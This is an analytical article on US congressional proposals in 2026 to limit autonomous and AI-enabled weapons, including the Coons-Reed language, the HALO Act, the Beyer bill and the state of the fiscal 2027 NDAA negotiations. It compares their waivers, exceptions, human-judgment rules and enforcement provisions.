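Emil Michael held that post during the dispute with Anthropic. Under the Coons-Reed bill, he or a successor could approve a weapon over the objections of officials who can now block it.

That under secretary could also "temporarily" waive the updated legal review before fielding if the military is deploying the system in a real conflict or for a compelling national interest. The waiver could last "longer than one year", presumably a mistake for "no longer than one year". As written, the clause sets no upper limit.

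The bill also tries to define appropriate levels of human judgment, but its two levels describe how dangerous a weapon is rather than how much judgment a human must exercise. A weapon is at Level 1 if a malfunction would pose little or no risk to human life or safety, and at Level 2 if the risk would be moderate to high. The loitering munition is plainly at Level 2, but the definition doesn't specify what its commander should do differently as a result. Just Security reports that the committee kept two tiers based on risk.

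The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation would have to make sure weapons work in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt. Most of the criteria resemble the directive's, and they also set no maximum error rate. Slotkin's comparison with trained human operators was part of her waiver, so it disappeared with the waiver. The director may also struggle to do the work, since the Pentagon's budget request, as Liang notes, would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

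Finally, the Pentagon would have to keep a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. This would help engineers notice if the same classifier confused tractors with tanks in three different exercises. But the repository could easily miss harm to civilians that wasn't caused by a system failure. For example, nobody has publicly attributed the school strike in Iran to an AI error, and commanders reportedly bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence, according to Just Security. If the software worked as designed but used old data, the strike might never appear in the repository.

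### An exception for unsupervised weapons

The Coons-Reed bill allows no waiver of the ban, but it has ten exceptions to its other rules. Most resemble the exclusions and exemptions in Directive 3000.09, such as those for mines, unguided munitions and supervised defensive weapons.

The bill's exceptions go further than the directive's, however. An exempt defensive gun would be excused from the human-judgment and monitoring requirements as well as the review. The testing rules apparently wouldn't apply either, because they cover only systems under the bill's general policy. The ban on lethal force would still apply, because the exceptions don't mention it.

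The most important exception is for weapons that no human operator continuously monitors. The Secretary would have to review such a weapon and find it "safer and more reliable" for its intended use than approved alternatives with continuous human supervision. The Secretary would then notify the congressional defense committees and wait 30 days. If any committee objected, the exception would not apply.

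The Army would probably take this route for a munition meant to work under jamming. It has one clear advantage over Slotkin's waiver: it compares the weapon with a supervised one instead of with human operators who may have no software to help them. But the exception doesn't require extraordinary circumstances and has no expiry date of its own.

The committees' power to object may not hold up in court. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress can't overturn an executive decision without passing a law, which a committee can't do. If a court struck out only the power to object, the Secretary could use the exception after just giving notice. A safer version would require Congress to approve each exception by law.

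### The House leaves the rules to the Pentagon

The Armed Services Committee's chairman, Mike Rogers, and its senior Democrat, Adam Smith, released a draft of the House bill, H.R. 8800, on May 26, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). The committee approved the bill late on June 4 after heated debates about the Iran war, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026).

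The provisions that Just Security describes include no equivalent of Slotkin's ban. Section 1524, from Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, would instead direct the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 to include requirements on human responsibility, human intervention, testing, training, record-keeping and reducing risk.

Section 1524 is broader in scope than S. 4113. The updated directive would have to cover AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" operational decisions about using force. That describes Maven, the targeting software that Slotkin's ban leaves out. The Senate's review rules also cover some AI used in targeting, but its ban on lethal force does not.

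The House text is weak because it lists topics the directive must cover without setting rules for them. The directive would have to address human intervention, but officials could comply by requiring operators to be able to intervene "where practicable", and they could loosen that wording a year later. Trump has already ordered a rewrite of the directive, so section 1524 would mostly add topics to a revision that is already under way.

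Two other House provisions are less relevant to the ban. Section 1502, also from Jacobs, would create a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Section 1089 would have the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group write doctrine for uncrewed autonomous systems, with no specific safeguard beyond following safety and legal requirements.

### The rival bills

Several members of Congress proposed stricter or broader rules outside the NDAA. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, or HALO Act, on June 8. It covers semi-autonomous weapons as well as autonomous ones if they use AI to generate, recommend or attack targets. Its definition of an autonomous weapon is wider than the directive's, because a weapon qualifies if it can identify, select *or* engage targets without further human intervention. Read literally, the definition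 could include an ordinary fire-and-forget missile.

Schiff's bill would make a "designated commander" accountable for each attack or class of attacks, however much AI contributed to it. This is meant to prevent people from blaming the software. But the bill defines the designated commander as the highest-ranking officer with command authority over the weapon, who could be a four-star general who has never heard of the munition used in the attack.

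Unlike S. 4113, the HALO Act deals directly with lost communications. If an uncrewed weapon loses its link, it may select and attack only targets that an authorized operator has already selected, so the loitering munition would have to stop searching for new targets. The rule may have a loophole, because it lists "specific types of targets" among the things an operator might have selected. The Army could argue that choosing a model of tank before launch was enough. That reading seems wrong, since the rule separately protects individual targets, but Schiff could remove the doubt by deleting a few words.

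Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* is mainly about managing AI across the department. It would require people to give extra scrutiny to uncertain or anomalous outputs, and the Pentagon to document and audit high-consequence uses. Liang notes that Gillibrand would also ban AI from nuclear targeting, whereas the Senate committee would ban it only from decisions to launch or detonate nuclear weapons.

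Only one of these bills was bipartisan, and it came from the House. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* on July 16 with Jacobs, Michigan Republican Tom Barrett and another member, and they announced it the next day. The bill would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for any intentionally lethal use of an autonomous or AI-enabled weapon, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). Because of the "or", an operator who only watched the weapon might satisfy the requirement. The bill would exempt missile defense. Barrett also proposed a House amendment on "offensive" force, which would presumably exclude defensive weapons too.

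The Beyer bill's toughest rule would require commanders, for five years after enactment, to verify AI-generated targets with a source that doesn't use AI. For the loitering munition, that could mean having a scout look at each tank before the attack, which would remove most of the reason for letting the munition find and attack tanks on its own.

The rule looks more practical for targeting software. According to Just Security, a Pentagon official said in a court filing that a version of the chatbot Grok had contributed to Maven workflows for striking 2,000 targets in 96 hours. Spending half an hour checking each target would take 1,000 hours of work, or about 11 analysts on duty at all times. The Pentagon can staff that, but finding enough independent information about each target would probably be harder.

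The five-year period is a little arbitrary because it runs from the date of the law rather than from when the military starts using a system. A weapon that enters service in the sixth year would need no such check, even though nobody would have experience with it.

| Bill | Weapons covered | Human role | Exemptions and waivers | Enforcement and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slotkin | Autonomous weapons that use AI | Appropriate judgment and supervision | The Secretary can waive the ban for up to a year, renewably | Certifications and notices to Congress |
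| Coons-Reed | Autonomous weapons and other military AI | Appropriate judgment, consistent monitoring and a way to deactivate the weapon | Ten exceptions, one for unmonitored weapons; no waiver of the ban | Annual reports to Congress until 2037 |
| Schiff | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use AI for targeting | A designated commander has ultimate control | Some systems skip the senior review | The commander is accountable; weapons keep records |
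| Gillibrand | Autonomous weapons and high-consequence AI | Extra human review of uncertain outputs | Exceptions in extraordinary circumstances; some notices can come late | Documentation and audits |
| Beyer-Barrett-Jacobs | Autonomous and AI-enabled weapons in intentionally lethal use | Oversight, approval or a human in the loop | Missile defense | Commanders verify AI-generated targets for five years |

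### Where the parties to the debate stand

Republicans disagree more about how detailed the rules should be than about whether humans should be involved. Those on the Senate committee accepted the Coons-Reed language, and Barrett backed a bill with a stricter check on targets. Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas worked with Kelly on a separate provision, now in the Senate's NDAA, to study whether troops lose essential skills when they rely on AI. Senator Mike Rounds worries that any policy will soon be out of date. The Republican-led House committee left the specifics to the Pentagon.

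Neither the Pentagon nor the White House seems to have taken a public position on the Senate's weapons ban as of December 5. Their general statements are mixed. Hegseth's "any lawful use" rule leaves Congress free to decide what is lawful, but he and Trump want the military to adopt AI faster. On November 20, Bessent counted the Shenzhen understanding among the major achievements of Trump's trip to Asia (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The administration would therefore find it awkward to attack the principle behind the ban, though it could still object to the reviews and records.

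Advocacy groups mostly prefer the Senate's version. In *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*, Rocco writes that Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the Senate version's reviews and incident repository and complained that the House had failed to strengthen human oversight. The group cites its own poll, in which 75% of Americans agreed that decisions about lethal force should involve meaningful human judgment instead of being left entirely to AI. The poll is weak evidence for any particular bill, since the Pentagon also agrees with that statement. On October 22, the Center for American Progress urged Congress to include robust guardrails in the final NDAA in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

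The civilian-protection critique in Just Security applies to all the Senate bills. None systematically requires the Pentagon to assess an AI system's potential harm to civilians before deploying it or to investigate AI's role in civilian deaths afterward, and none limits the pace of an AI-assisted campaign. The monitoring group Airwars counted 17,000 US and Israeli targets in Iran over 40 days and called the pace nearly unprecedented in modern conflict. AI may not have caused that pace, but a requirement for human judgment is less effective if nobody has time to exercise that judgment. Schiff's bill comes closest to meeting the critique because it requires tests in settings with a realistic civilian presence.

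### Where the NDAA stands in December 2026

Disputes unrelated to autonomous weapons complicated the defense bill's passage. In mid-July, Senate Democrats blocked the Senate version to protest the Iran war, which also held up the weapons limits their colleagues had written. The House passed its version 216 to 212 on July 22, mostly along party lines, as Lee (2026) reports in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*. House leaders arranged to attach the SAVE America Act, a voter identification bill that had stalled in the Senate. Trump had said he would sign no other legislation until Congress sent him that bill.

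The Senate apparently hadn't passed its own version by October 15, when *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the bill that the full House had passed with the Senate committee's bill.

A stalled Senate bill doesn't necessarily stop the NDAA, because the leaders of the two armed services committees can negotiate a joint text. They did this for fiscal 2026 without a formal conference committee and released the result on December 8, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*. Unlike this year, however, the Senate had passed its own version. If the leaders follow the same practice now, Reed will help decide what happens to language he wrote.

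As of December 4, negotiators had not released this year's text. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that it could appear as soon as that week. The day before, negotiators had received the last major approval they needed for a package of chip-export controls. There was no public sign whether they had kept the Senate's weapons ban, the House's instruction to update the directive, or parts of both.

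Both houses would still have to pass the negotiated text, and Trump would have to sign it. Presidents rarely veto the NDAA, but Trump vetoed the fiscal 2021 bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode the veto. S. 4113 itself will expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and Slotkin would then have to reintroduce it.
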